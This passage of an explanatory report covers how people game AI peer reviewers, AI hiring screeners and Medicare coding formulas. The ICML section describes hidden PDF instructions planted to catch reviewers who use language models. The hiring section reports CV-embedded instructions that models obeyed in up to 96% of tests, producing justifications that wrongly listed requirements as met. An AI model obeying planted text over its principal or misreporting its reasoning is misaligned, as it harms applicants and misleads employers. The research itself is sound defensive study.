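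Emi found the opposite at a real conference, ICLR, where papers with more AI-written text received lower scores. But people wrote at least part of most of those reviews, and authors who let AI write most of a paper may also have done weaker research. Li and colleagues reduced the second problem by matching papers on topic, but their conference was simulated. Emi's result is a reason not to assume that heavy use of AI helps authors while people still write most reviews.

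### Agreement among AI reviewers

Two AI reviewers are more likely to agree than two human reviewers are. In Baumann and colleagues' sample of 60 papers, GPT-5.1's and Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.49, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.14 between pairs of human reviewers and 0.15 between AI and human reviewers.

High agreement would be welcome if it meant that AI reviewers were better at recognising good research. Human scores are so noisy that even an excellent judge would correlate weakly with them. But if AI and human reviewers were judging the same quality and differed only in random error, the correlation between them should be about

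√(0.49 × 0.14) ≈ 0.26

The observed 0.15 is lower, which suggests that the AI reviewers also share preferences that people don't have. With only 60 papers, the gap could be partly chance.

GPT-5.1's reviews of different papers were also 37% more similar to one another than human reviews were, and Claude's were 18% more similar. Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers included the question "how does the method handle ...?" An author can prepare for such a predictable question without knowing anything else about the reviewer. Part of the similarity between reviews comes from using the same prompt every time. Among real ICLR reviews, where people presumably used many prompts and models, the fully AI-written ones were only about 4% more similar to one another than the rest were.

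Authors gain more from gaming AI reviewers that share preferences. Suppose a rewrite adds 0.45 points to any AI reviewer's score and nothing to a human's, although nobody has tested the assumption about humans. The average score then rises by 0.45 whether a paper has three AI reviewers or thirty, because adding reviewers cancels out only their random errors. With one AI reviewer and two humans, the average rises by 0.15. If 21% of reviews are AI-written, as Emi estimates for ICLR, the expected gain is only about 0.09 points, but the rewrite costs the author just $0.25.

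Baumann and colleagues argue that human reviewers' errors partly cancel out because people have different expertise and biases, and that a trick that works on one reviewer may fail on the next. But this variety also makes decisions depend more on luck. Hatzel and colleagues cite an experiment at the 2021 NeurIPS conference in which two committees judged the same papers, and one committee rejected about half of those the other accepted.

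#### Whether noisy scores deter gaming

Random variation in an AI reviewer's scores gives only weak protection against gaming. In *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, Georgantas (2026) measured this variation for AIPR, a commercial tool he founded that scores papers from 0 to 100. Repeated scores for the same paper typically had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, compared with 2.8 when the same model received a one-paragraph prompt.

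An author testing edits against the noisier version would need 16 times as many scores to measure a small improvement as precisely, because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of scores. An author could afford this at less than $1 a review, the cost in the AAAI pilot, though it might have been prohibitive with human reviewers. Noise also hurts honest authors, whose papers may fail because of one unlucky reading.

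A steadier score is fairer to authors, but it also makes practice more efficient for those who want to game it. Georgantas did not test gaming, but his analysis of AIPR's mistakes shows where gaming might succeed. The tool was good at identifying weak papers overall. In a sample of 300 ICLR submissions, half of which the conference had rejected, rejected papers made up 90% of the lowest-scoring fifth. The weak papers it scored too highly tended to be competently written, with a flaw in the contribution itself or one that only an experiment or a new derivation would reveal, and laundering makes more weak papers look like these.

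### ICML's test for reviewers

A conference that wants human judgement also has to stop reviewers from handing the work to AI. ICML had two policies for its 2026 conference. Policy A banned reviewers from using language models, and Policy B let them use one to help understand papers and polish reviews. ICML's *LLM Policy* explains that the conference had both partly out of respect for authors who did not want anyone to feed their papers to a language model. Only reviewers who had chosen Policy A, or said they were happy with either, worked under the ban.

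The organisers then planted a test in the papers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe how it worked:

1. The organisers compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper.
2. They added text to the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, that told any language model to include both phrases in its review.
3. They searched the reviews written under Policy A for the phrases.
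4. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was merely reporting it.

The test flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1% of all reviews submitted. ICML deleted the flagged reviews. It also removed 51 of the reviewers from the pool because the test had flagged more than half of their reviews.

ICML requires each paper to nominate a *reciprocal reviewer*, usually one of its authors, who reviews other submissions in return. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 had this role, and as a penalty ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions. The rejections also affected co-authors who had done nothing wrong.

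The test itself was very unlikely to flag honest reviewers. The chance of drawing a particular pair of phrases was less than one in ten billion, and Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 0.0001. By contrast, insurers' automatic downcoding can cut payments to doctors who coded correctly.

The test probably missed many violations. Most of the models the organisers tried followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but a reviewer could remove the hidden text or rewrite the model's answer. The test mainly caught reviewers who gave the PDF to a model and pasted the result into the review form. Hundreds were caught even though the method was public for almost the whole review period. As with German birth weights and heart-failure codes, not everyone who could benefit from a public rule used it.

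Baumann and colleagues call a ban like Policy A impossible to enforce. Their claim may be true of careful violations, but careless ones can be caught. A reviewer who puts a model's assessment into her own words leaves no planted phrase in her review. The test would also fail if developers trained models to ignore instructions hidden in documents.

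## Job applicants and AI screening

Employers used to learn something from the mere fact that an applicant had tailored a letter to the job, because writing one took effort. Economists call this *costly signalling*, following a 1973 paper by Michael Spence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tailored letter raises an applicant's expected earnings by $10. If writing one takes $5 worth of a strong applicant's time and $15 worth of a weak one's, only strong applicants will bother, and employers can treat a tailored letter as a sign of ability. If AI cuts the cost to $1 for both, everyone sends one and employers learn nothing from it. Unequal costs help deserving applicants here because theirs are lower, whereas in the earlier model unequal manipulation costs hurt some deserving submitters.

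### Tailored letters on Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured this signal on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short digital jobs and workers reply with a price and a written proposal. They analysed about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. A language model scored proposals from 0 to 18, based mainly on how closely they engaged with the particular job. Proposals copied almost word for word from a worker's other applications got no credit for tailoring. The researchers measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job and the application. Before ChatGPT, this averaged about a minute and a half.

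Even that small effort was informative. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as a $26 price cut. Individual workers wrote more tailored proposals when they spent longer on them. Among workers who were hired, those who had spent longer on their proposals were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating.

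In April 2023 the website added a button that wrote the proposal for the worker. In the last four months of the data, proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Workers who spent longer on these AI-written proposals tended to get lower scores. Across all proposals, an improvement of one standard deviation was now worth only $15, and a high score no longer predicted that a hired worker would do the job well. The time a worker spent on the proposal still predicted this, but employers cannot see how long a worker spent.

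To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert modelled the market using data from before ChatGPT. They first worked out how a worker's chance of getting a job depended on the price and the time spent on the proposal. They assumed that workers chose both to their own advantage, which let them infer each worker's ability and cost of doing the job. They then estimated how much employers would pay for ability. Finally, they simulated the same market without informative proposals, so employers had to choose by price and visible characteristics such as reputation and country.

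In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Visible characteristics were a poor substitute for proposals because they explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Able workers also tended to have higher costs, so they found it harder to compete on price. Average wages fell by 5%, and employers filled 1.5% fewer jobs.

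The 19% fall is a prediction for a market in which proposals carry no information. Employers on the real website still gave proposals some weight in 2024, so the actual fall may be smaller. The prediction also assumes that more able workers find it easier to put effort into an application. The five-star ratings support this assumption, although they exist only for workers who were hired.

### How employers responded

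In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied how employers responded to the same writing tool. They analysed more than 5 million letters from eight months of 2023, measuring tailoring by how many keywords a letter shared with the job post. After the tool launched, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) fell by 52%. It fell more among experienced employers, and it fell even for letters written without the tool, presumably because employers couldn't tell which ones those were. Some of the change may be due to GPT-4, which came out a month before the tool.

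Employers turned to work histories instead. The correlation between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs on the website, rose by 22%. A work history is harder to fake than a letter, but newcomers don't have one.

Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or the share of jobs completed. The completion figures are mild evidence against a large drop in hired workers' ability. But workers used the tool for only about 17% of letters, and a fall in hiring as small as the simulated 1.5% would be hard to detect. The study also did not estimate workers' ability, so the predicted 19% remains untested.

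Workers whose earlier letters were poorly tailored gained the most from the tool, which helps explain why the signal weakened. According to *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, AI's effect on screening depends on whether applicants with more or less expertise gain the most from it. If those with less expertise gain the most, strong and weak applications become harder to tell apart.

*Labor market signals* (2026) found in two field experiments that AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not increase interview invitations. Most of the improvement was in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters that applicants had written themselves.

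Some kinds of writing assistance increase hiring. In *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires*, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025) report an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers. Those who received help with their CVs were 8% more likely to get a job. Cui and colleagues note that the tool was not generative and that employers were no less satisfied with the people they hired. Clearer writing may make an applicant's real qualifications easier to see, whereas an AI-written letter can make her seem to have thought about a job she has barely read about.

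### When job posts become cheap

Employers also send signals that take effort, since writing a careful job post suggests that they intend to hire someone. *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) reports an experiment that offered randomly chosen employers on an online labour market an AI-written first draft of a job post. These employers were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but the number of matches did not rise.

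The extra posts came from employers who were less intent on hiring, and the AI-assisted posts were more generic, so jobseekers wasted time on applications that were unlikely to lead to a job. Wiles and Horton estimate that the resulting losses were six times as large as the time employers saved. This didn't require deception by either side, because the tool made posting so easy that a post no longer showed much commitment to hiring.

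Employers also have more applications to read. In Galdin and Silbert's data from Freelancer.com, the average coding job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT's release and 63 afterwards. Employers now have a reason to use AI for the first round of screening, because they receive twice as many letters and each one is less informative.

### Do AI evaluators favour their own writing?

Most evidence on AI screening comes from laboratory audits, in which researchers give models CVs and record the models' choices. These audits can show how an evaluator treats two versions of the same application, but because nobody gets or loses a job, they can't show how much the difference matters in an employer's full hiring process.

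One concern is *self-preference*, the tendency of an AI evaluator to score text written by the same model above equally good text from another source. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested for it with 2,245 CVs that people had written before language models were in wide use. They removed the summary at the top of each CV and had a model write a new one of typical length from the rest. The same model then compared the two summaries, in random order and without seeing the rest of the CV, and chose the one it judged stronger.

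After the researchers adjusted for measurable differences in wording, tone, length and closeness to the rest of the CV, the larger models still favoured their own summaries by 67 to 82 percentage points. A gap of 82 points means a model would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. The gap was 28 points for one smaller model and 12 for another, and the smallest model did not favour its own writing.

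The adjustment could have missed some real differences in quality, so Xu and colleagues also asked people to judge a small sample of pairs without knowing who had written each summary. The three models in this check consistently chose their own summaries, even where people thought the human one was better. Models still preferred their own versions, though usually less strongly, when they had only polished the human summaries.

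A model that favours its own summary over a person's might be favouring AI-written text in general. Comparisons between models suggest that this general preference explains much of the gap. With the same adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over those of two other models by only 12 to 16 points. Llama 3.3 showed little self-preference, and GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's summaries over its own. An applicant may therefore gain a lot from using AI, but much less from using the same model as the employer.

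Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations to see how the preference might affect shortlists. In each round they entered five candidates twice each, once with the human summary and once with a summary written by the evaluator's own model. The evaluator had to pick four of the ten entries, so an unbiased one would pick two of each kind on average. Entries with the AI summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture.

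The simulation probably overstates the advantage of matching the evaluator. Every AI-written entry came from the evaluator's own model, and the rest used no AI. Real applicants use many models, and their rivals often use AI too.

Two simple changes reduced the preference. Telling the evaluator to ignore whether a person or an AI had written a summary cut GPT-4o's gap from 82 points to 61 and Llama's from 79 to 30. Letting two small models vote alongside the main one cut the gaps to 30 and 23. But the vote would also dilute the preference if the small models chose almost at random, and it might then lead to worse decisions about the candidates.

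### Eleven writers and nine evaluators

In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters which model applicants use if they all use AI. They used newer models and a much larger set of comparisons. They matched each of ten real job advertisements, from primary school teacher to chief financial officer, with 50 real CVs. Half of the 50 were the closest matches by a text-similarity measure, and the other half were moderate matches.

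Eleven models each wrote a letter for every candidate, 5,500 letters in total, and were told not to invent qualifications. Nine of the eleven also scored the applications from 1 to 10. Each of the nine scored the CV alone, the letter alone, and the two together, four times each. This produced 18,000 scores for CVs, 198,000 for letters and 198,000 for the combination, a total of 414,000.

Pagan and colleagues then measured how far each model's letters scored above or below the average letter for the same candidate. Because the candidate was the same in each comparison, the difference came from the writing. The scores for three of the writers show how much the CV altered the results.

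| Writing model | Average advantage, letter alone | Average advantage, letter and CV |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.45 | +0.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.44 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.12 | +0.12 |

The largest advantage fell from 0.45 points to 0.12 once evaluators could see the CV. By comparison, the stronger half of the candidates scored 2.25 points above the weaker half on their CVs alone. Evaluators also agreed less about which model had written the best letter, and the average correlation between their rankings fell from 0.63 to 0.27. Their agreement about the candidates stayed above 0.9.

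Some self-preference remained with the CV present, but it was small. On a ten-point scale, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above average and GPT-5-mini scored its own 0.19 above, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no self-preference.

The CV's effect on bias varied between evaluators. Pagan and colleagues also ranked the eleven letters for each candidate and measured how far each evaluator's average rankings departed from neutral. With the CV, Gemini 3.5 Flash went from the most biased of the nine evaluators to the least, but DeepSeek V3.2 became more biased than any evaluator had been with letters alone. An employer would therefore have to test the model it plans to use.

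#### Who loses a place

A small advantage matters most to candidates near the cutoff. To measure this, Pagan and colleagues had each evaluator rank the 50 candidates by CV and treated the top 25 as the shortlist. They then gave one model's letters to the top 25 and another's to the bottom 25, and counted how many of the top 25 lost their places.

Even when the same model wrote everyone's letters, about two of the 25 lost their places. In the worst pairing, the stronger candidates had letters by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, and the weaker ones had letters by DeepSeek V3.2. This displaced another 1.8 on average, roughly doubling the total. With some evaluators and pairings, the extra loss reached 3.2.

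These are worst cases because they assume that every strong candidate used the least favoured model, and a real pool would not divide so neatly. The "strong" candidates were the better-matched half of the pool, and even with a letter they averaged only 4.8 out of 10, below the range that the scoring instructions described as a strong match. The researchers had also paired the CVs with the jobs, so none of these people had applied for the job in question.

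Pagan and colleagues worry that poorer applicants will lose out because they rely on free models that run on their own computers. The two models of this kind in the study came last, but both were also small, so the study cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of where a model runs. Many applicants who don't pay for AI use the free versions of commercial chatbots, so they may be at less of a disadvantage.

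### The style that evaluators reward

To find out why some letters did better, Pagan and colleagues measured features such as length, readability, emotional tone and similarity to the job advertisement, then estimated how each was related to the score. For letters alone, similarity to the advertisement had the strongest relationship, nearly three times that of readability. All nine evaluators rewarded this similarity and penalised letters with many paragraphs and letters with an angry or neutral tone.

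The measured features are consistent with how the writing models ranked. GPT-4o-mini's letters followed the job advertisement most closely and had almost the largest advantage when evaluators saw only the letter. DeepSeek-R1-8B wrote the shortest letters, and evaluators preferred longer ones. Claude Haiku 4.5's letters were the hardest to read, but their long words and assertive tone partly made up for this. Together, the measured features explained almost as much of the remaining variation in scores as the identity of the writing model did, so evaluators seem to respond more to style than to some hidden signature of the model.

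An applicant could therefore get much of the advantage by asking any model for a letter that echoes the advertisement. Pagan and colleagues did not test this by changing one feature at a time, and features that occur together in ordinary letters might not help on their own. Still, results from rewriting scientific papers suggest that changing only the presentation can raise an AI evaluator's score.

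When evaluators could also see the CV, they rewarded letters as strongly for resembling the CV as for resembling the advertisement. This may be why GPT-4o-mini lost its lead. A letter can repeat every requirement in the advertisement, but an evaluator with the CV can check whether the candidate meets them.

The smaller writer advantage is a good reason to rely on evidence that is hard for applicants to change. Applicants can rewrite a letter with almost no effort, but a degree or work experience takes years to acquire. The employers on Freelancer.com likewise gave more weight to work histories.

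A CV is hard to alter only if someone checks it. Pagan and colleagues kept each CV fixed while they varied the letter, so the 0.12-point advantage they found is for cases where nobody has gamed the CV. Xu and colleagues found large preferences for AI-written summaries within CVs, and an applicant can also exaggerate her duties or invent a skill. Comparing a letter with an unverified CV gives an evaluator no independent check, because the applicant wrote both.

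### Instructions inside applications

Some applicants put text in a CV that tells an AI evaluator what to decide. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested how four models handled such text in synthetic CVs. Without protection, the models followed it in up to about 96% of tests. Clearly marking the CV as material to judge, separate from the employer's instructions, cut this to below 6% at best. The benefit varied between models, and one kept following the text under a protection that worked well for others.

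An AI evaluator's explanations are not a reliable safeguard against manipulation. Roy and colleagues examined 93 cases in which an unauthorised request, either in a CV or from someone inside the company, had reversed the evaluator's decision. In every case, the justification contained a new error or contradiction. Sometimes the justification wrongly listed a requirement as met, so a recruiter who read only the explanation might see nothing wrong.

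The audit tested fixed attacks, and an applicant who kept adjusting the text might succeed more often. Separating content from instructions also does not stop style from affecting the score, so an evaluator that ignores every command in a letter may still rate it higher for echoing the job advertisement.

### Gaming and luck

Applicants game an AI evaluator when they plant an instruction for it in an application, or practise on a similar model to find the wording that scores highest. Two equally qualified applicants might also each ask a model for help with a cover letter, one using GPT-5-mini because her university provides it and the other using a small model on his laptop. If the evaluator prefers her letter, she has gained an advantage without trying to game the evaluator.

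Chance can also affect the result through the order in which CVs are presented, which applicants don't control. When Roy and colleagues asked four models to compare two CVs, all four chose the stronger candidate more often if her CV came second.

Penalties make sense for planted instructions, because applicants can choose not to plant them. Penalising someone who happened to use a writing tool the evaluator favours would be unfair, and it would be difficult because employers generally can't tell which tool an applicant used. The employer has to correct this bias in its own evaluator, for example by choosing a model that is less sensitive to the source of a letter or by giving letters less weight.

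Once applicants learn which tools an evaluator favours, they can game it by choosing one deliberately instead of benefiting by luck. Pagan and colleagues consider this risk modest because the preferences change as companies update their models. Their results also show how an applicant could choose the wrong tool. Someone who tested letters without a CV would choose GPT-4o-mini over GPT-5-mini, but would then get the lower score from an evaluator that read the letter and CV together.

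## How payers changed their formulas and audits

Since 2010, Medicare has been changing how it pays private insurers in response to heavy coding of diagnoses, whereas employers have had only a few years to adjust to AI-written applications. Medicare has cut every plan's risk scores by the same percentage, stopped paying for some diagnoses, restricted where diagnoses can come from and checked codes against patients' charts.

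### The same deduction for every plan

The law has required a deduction from private plans' risk scores since 2010. According to MedPAC, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) deducted 3.41% a year until 2013. Congress then set a minimum deduction of about 4.9% for 2014, which rose to 5.9% by 2018. CMS could deduct more than the minimum but never has, and its *2027 Announcement*, the final notice of that year's payment rules, keeps the deduction at 5.9%.

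Suppose two plans have identical members, who would average a risk score of 1.00 in traditional Medicare. The government pays $12,000 for a member with a score of 1.00 (the figures are invented). Plan A records diagnoses as traditional Medicare does. Plan B's coding raises its scores by 15%.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score as recorded | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| Score after the 5.9% deduction | 0.941 | 1.082 |
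| Payment per member | $11,292 | $12,986 |
| Compared with $12,000 | $708 too little | $986 too much |
| Payment for one more diagnosis worth 0.20 | $2,258 | $2,258 |

Plan A loses $708 per member for extra coding it never did. To get back to $12,000, it would have to code 6.3% more heavily than traditional Medicare, so the deduction gives it a reason to copy its rival. The deduction also does little to discourage either plan from adding codes, because an extra diagnosis that would have brought in $2,400 without it still brings in $2,258.

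A larger deduction would have the same faults. MedPAC calculates that a deduction of 9.3% would cancel the average effect of coding in 2026. At that rate, Plan A would lose $1,116 per member and Plan B would still gain $517.

MedPAC's estimates show that insurers' coding outgrew the deduction after 2018. Even if the deduction tracked the industry average each year, most insurers would still have a strong incentive to code more, because most of any cut an insurer caused would fall on its rivals. Hospitals were in the same position with DRG weights. UnitedHealth, the largest insurer, would bear more of the cut it caused because it had 29% of members in 2025.

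MedPAC has suggested sorting insurers' contracts into tiers of low, medium and high coding intensity, with a bigger deduction for each higher tier. Several organisations asked for something similar for 2027, but the agency said its analysis had found the uniform minimum deduction sufficient. Tiers would be fairer to Plan A, but an extra diagnosis within a tier would still earn almost its full payment, and an insurer near a boundary would have reason to stay just below it. A separate deduction for every contract would weaken the incentive much further, but MedPAC's method treats any illness that demographics don't explain as coding, so a small plan with unusually sick members could lose money for treating them.

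### Removing and equalising diagnoses

The revised risk formula, V28, changes how much Medicare pays private plans for particular diagnoses. It drops some diagnoses that private plans recorded far more often than traditional Medicare did. One is angina, a type of chest pain, which the heaviest-coding fifth of contracts had recorded 2.5 times as often. V28 also gives diabetes the same weight with or without complications, because private plans had recorded unusually many complicated cases.

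In a MedPAC example of payments before V28, an insurer would have received $8,010 in 2022 for an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes, or $11,630 if it also recorded vascular disease. Vascular disease is one of the areas where V28 removed the most influential codes.

Medicare phased in the new formula, V28, with a weight of one-third in 2024, two-thirds in 2025 and full weight in 2026. Johnson, in *Medicare Advantage coding intensity during the first year*, applied the old and new formulas to the same year's diagnoses. Private plan members' scores for 2024 were 18% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare under the old formula and 9% higher under V28. Before rounding, the difference is 8.8 percentage points, which MedPAC spreads over the phase-in at 2.9 points a year. V28 saved about $10 billion in 2024, even at one-third weight.

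V28 also took the most from the heaviest coders, which the uniform deduction could not do.

| Insurer's coding intensity under the old formula | Share of members | Average change under V28, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 0% below traditional Medicare | 4.8% | −1.6 |
| 0% to 5% above | 9.1% | −7.9 |
| 5% to 10% above | 4.2% | −5.0 |
| 10% to 15% above | 19.3% | −5.5 |
| 15% to 20% above | 30.8% | −8.5 |
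| 20% to 25% above | 20.0% | −11.5 |
| More than 25% above | 1.5% | −23.3 |

The insurers in the second row are an exception. They had coded only slightly more than traditional Medicare, and V28 put them below it on average, before the 5.9% deduction. Insurers with similar totals under the old formula could also have very different ones under V28, depending on which codes they had relied on. Three that had been between 14.5% and 14.9% fell to 0.5%, 8.6% and 11.8%.

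Removing codes can close only part of the coding gap. Johnson found that the removed codes accounted for 30% of the difference in recording rates among the ten conditions that had contributed most to the gap. The other 70% remains, mainly in diabetes, heart failure, chronic lung disease and morbid obesity. These conditions are common and expensive, and if Medicare stopped paying for them, insurers would again profit by avoiding people who have them. Equal weights have a milder version of the same drawback, since Medicare then pays too little for diabetics who really do have complications.

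#### Whether insurers are adapting to V28

MedPAC projects that a 4% excess, worth $22 billion, will remain in 2026. That projection depends on how insurers respond to the new prices, and the first year's results show little about this. Scores for 2024 come from diagnoses made in 2023, before V28 affected any payments, so Johnson's comparison mainly shows the effect of applying new prices to old coding habits.

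MedPAC had expected insurers to adapt sooner. It assumed that coding would grow faster under V28 than under the old formula, narrowing the gap between the two to 6.9 points in 2024, but the actual gap was 8.8 points. This is only weak evidence against rapid adaptation, because insurers had so little time.

An earlier revision suggests that organisations will adapt. Between 2014 and 2016, Medicare phased in a formula that also removed heavily coded diagnoses and lowered coding intensity by about 2.5 points. MedPAC found that coding intensity grew unusually fast between 2014 and 2015. The V28 training and software that Correa and Patil describe suggest the same.

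CMS's own forecast suggests that coding intensity has grown slowly so far, but the forecast extends past trends, so it would not reveal a new response to V28. The *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026) projects that private plans' risk scores will rise by 2.5% in 2027 because of changes in coding and population. The formula corrects for about 1.8 points of that, the average annual rise in traditional Medicare scores from 2022 to 2025. The remaining 0.7 points match MedPAC's estimate of how fast coding intensity has been growing, which also extends past trends. MedPAC expects its first estimate of the trend under V28 next year.

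Insurers have also already adapted by adjusting their bids. Each insurer bids the cost of covering a member, and if the bid is below a benchmark, it receives part of the difference and spends most of that money on extra benefits. The adjusted bids kept these payments at a record average of $222 per member per month in 2026, even with V28 fully in force.

Medicare had planned to revise the formula again for 2027 by recalculating it from 2023 diagnoses and 2024 spending instead of 2018 and 2019 data. The whole proposal would have raised payments by 0.09%. It drew nearly 47,000 comments, a record, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027*. In April 2026 the agency dropped the recalculation to give insurers more time to adjust to V28, and the final increase was 2.48%, or more than $13 billion.

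### Where a diagnosis may come from

The final notice for 2027 did keep a new limit on chart reviews. Insurers have been able to submit a diagnosis from a patient's chart without saying which appointment it came from. From 2027 these *unlinked* diagnoses will no longer count towards risk scores, except for members who were with a different private Medicare insurer the year before. The agency made this exception because a new insurer may not be able to match a diagnosis to a previous insurer's appointment records.

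Insurers submitted 88.8 million unlinked records in 2023. The agency tried to match each one to a reported appointment by patient, billing provider and date, allowing three days' difference, but found no match for about 85%. The diagnoses could still be correct, because insurers don't report every appointment. The agency thinks most of the records should have been submitted as appointments or linked to existing ones.

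It expects the new limit to reduce payments by 1.53%, or by 1.78% without the exception. Correa and Patil estimate that the proposed version would save about $7 billion in 2027.

Insurers can recover some of this money by linking the records. About 13 million of the 2023 records matched an appointment already on file, so those should be easy to link. For the rest, an insurer would need to find the appointment and report it. Payments for 2027 depend on diagnoses made in 2026, and insurers have until at least the end of January 2028 to submit them. One organisation warned that linking records this way could limit the policy's effect. The agency replied that it wanted to know which service each diagnosis came from, and was not aiming for a particular change in risk scores.

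The rule should help with that narrower aim even if payments recover. An insurer that wants to invent a diagnosis now has to attach it to a particular appointment, which an auditor can check. But the rule doesn't address accurate diagnoses that traditional Medicare would have missed. The notice also excludes diagnoses from telephone-only appointments, but Medicare's guidance already barred them, so the estimated effect is 0.00%.

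Diagnoses from linked chart reviews and health risk assessments still count. In 2016, MedPAC recommended that Medicare ignore diagnoses that appear only in an assessment, in both private plans and traditional Medicare. It also recommended using two years of diagnoses instead of one. If a doctor in traditional Medicare lists a patient's diabetes every other year, a one-year formula misses it half the time, while a two-year formula always counts it. Private insurers would therefore gain less from getting every condition recorded every year. MedPAC would apply a deduction only to any remaining difference between private plans and traditional Medicare.

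### How large a penalty would deter a false code

Limits on sources make false codes harder to submit, but an insurer will still profit from them unless it expects to be caught and penalised. Let g be the payment for a false code, p the chance that an audit catches it, and F the penalty on top of repaying g. The insurer keeps g with probability 1 − p and loses F with probability p. A false code stops being profitable when

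pF ≥ (1 − p)g, or F ≥ g(1 − p)/p

If auditors catch an unsupported $3,000 code 2% of the time, the penalty has to be at least $3,000 × 0.98 ÷ 0.02 = $147,000, or 49 times the insurer's gain, to remove the expected profit.

| Chance of being caught | Penalty needed beyond repayment |
|---|---|
| 2% | $147,000 |
| 10% | $27,000 |
| 25% | $9,000 |
| 50% | $3,000 |
| 100% | none |

Penalties this large also affect honest insurers if auditors sometimes reject accurate codes. With a 2% audit rate and the $147,000 penalty, a $3,000 code that auditors would accept 75% of the time is worth $2,250 on average. An insurer that fears a large loss might leave the code out, even if the patient has the condition.

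Medicare's own audits have usually imposed no such penalty. An insurer has to return the payment for a diagnosis its charts don't support. By the formula, repayment alone deters false codes only if auditors catch every one.

Audits have caught very few false codes. For payments up to 2017, Medicare's administrators audited about 5% of insurers' contracts a year and checked 201 members in each. In a contract with 50,000 eligible members, each member had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being sampled. At that rate, the penalty for a false code worth $3,000 would have to be about $15 million to deter it. Audits of 2007 payments covered 37 contracts and recovered $13.7 million, and there were no audits for the next three years. Of 90 audits for 2011 to 2013, 71 found that the government had overpaid.

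#### Extrapolating from a sample

A rule issued in 2023 would have made audits much more powerful by letting the administrators apply the error rate in a sample to every member of the contract who was eligible for audit. If 10% of the sampled payments were wrong, the insurer would repay 10% of the payments for the whole eligible group. A false code would then cost the insurer money whenever auditors chose its contract, even if they didn't look at that member. At the old audit rate, the chance of a false code costing the insurer money would rise from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20. If auditors sampled every contract every year, repayment alone could remove the profit from false codes.

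In May 2025, Medicare announced plans to audit every eligible contract. It had chosen 58 contracts for its audits of 2018 payments, and it chose 355 for its audits of 2019 payments. But for the 2019 audits it limited the eligible group to the 10% of each contract's members whose scores it expected to fall most, so it would extrapolate the results to fewer people.

In September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the 2023 rule in a case brought by the insurer Humana. The dispute was over Medicare's decision to abandon an offset it had planned in 2012 to account for unsupported diagnoses in traditional Medicare's records. *CMS Appeals Humana v. Becerra*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that Medicare had changed its main reason for abandoning the offset without giving the public a proper chance to comment.

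Insurers' case for the offset has some merit. Suppose diabetes adds $3,000 a year to a patient's costs, but a fifth of the diabetes codes in traditional Medicare are false. The average extra cost per code is then $2,400, so Medicare pays private plans that amount for each code. A plan with the same error rate and 100 diabetes codes receives $240,000, which equals the extra cost of its 80 patients who have diabetes. If auditors then make it repay the money for the 20 false codes, it is left with $192,000 for the same patients. Under this argument, a plan with a higher error rate than traditional Medicare would still owe money, but less than the full amount it received for false codes.

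The government appealed, and Economists and Health Policy Scholars (2026) filed a brief supporting it in March 2026. The agency told insurers that it would obey the court's order but still audit later years, according to Veradigm's *CMS Appeals Court Ruling on Medicare Advantage RADV*. While the order stands, it is uncertain how much those audits can recover for members outside the audited sample.

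The health department's inspector general runs separate audits that target diagnoses likely to be wrong. In at least 30 contracts, the office found no support in patients' charts for 70% of the codes it checked. Stroke diagnoses that appeared on a single doctor's bill, with no matching hospital record, were wrong 96% of the time, usually because the patient had had the stroke in the past. These rates are a poor guide to errors in ordinary codes, because the office picked suspicious ones. Its latest findings came years after the payments. *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports almost $180 million in overpayments to two plans over two years, starting in 2020.

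### False Claims Act settlements

Larger penalties come from lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its loss plus a fine for each false claim. Without the fines, triple damages would make F equal to 2g, and a false code would stop being profitable once the chance of being caught reached one in three.

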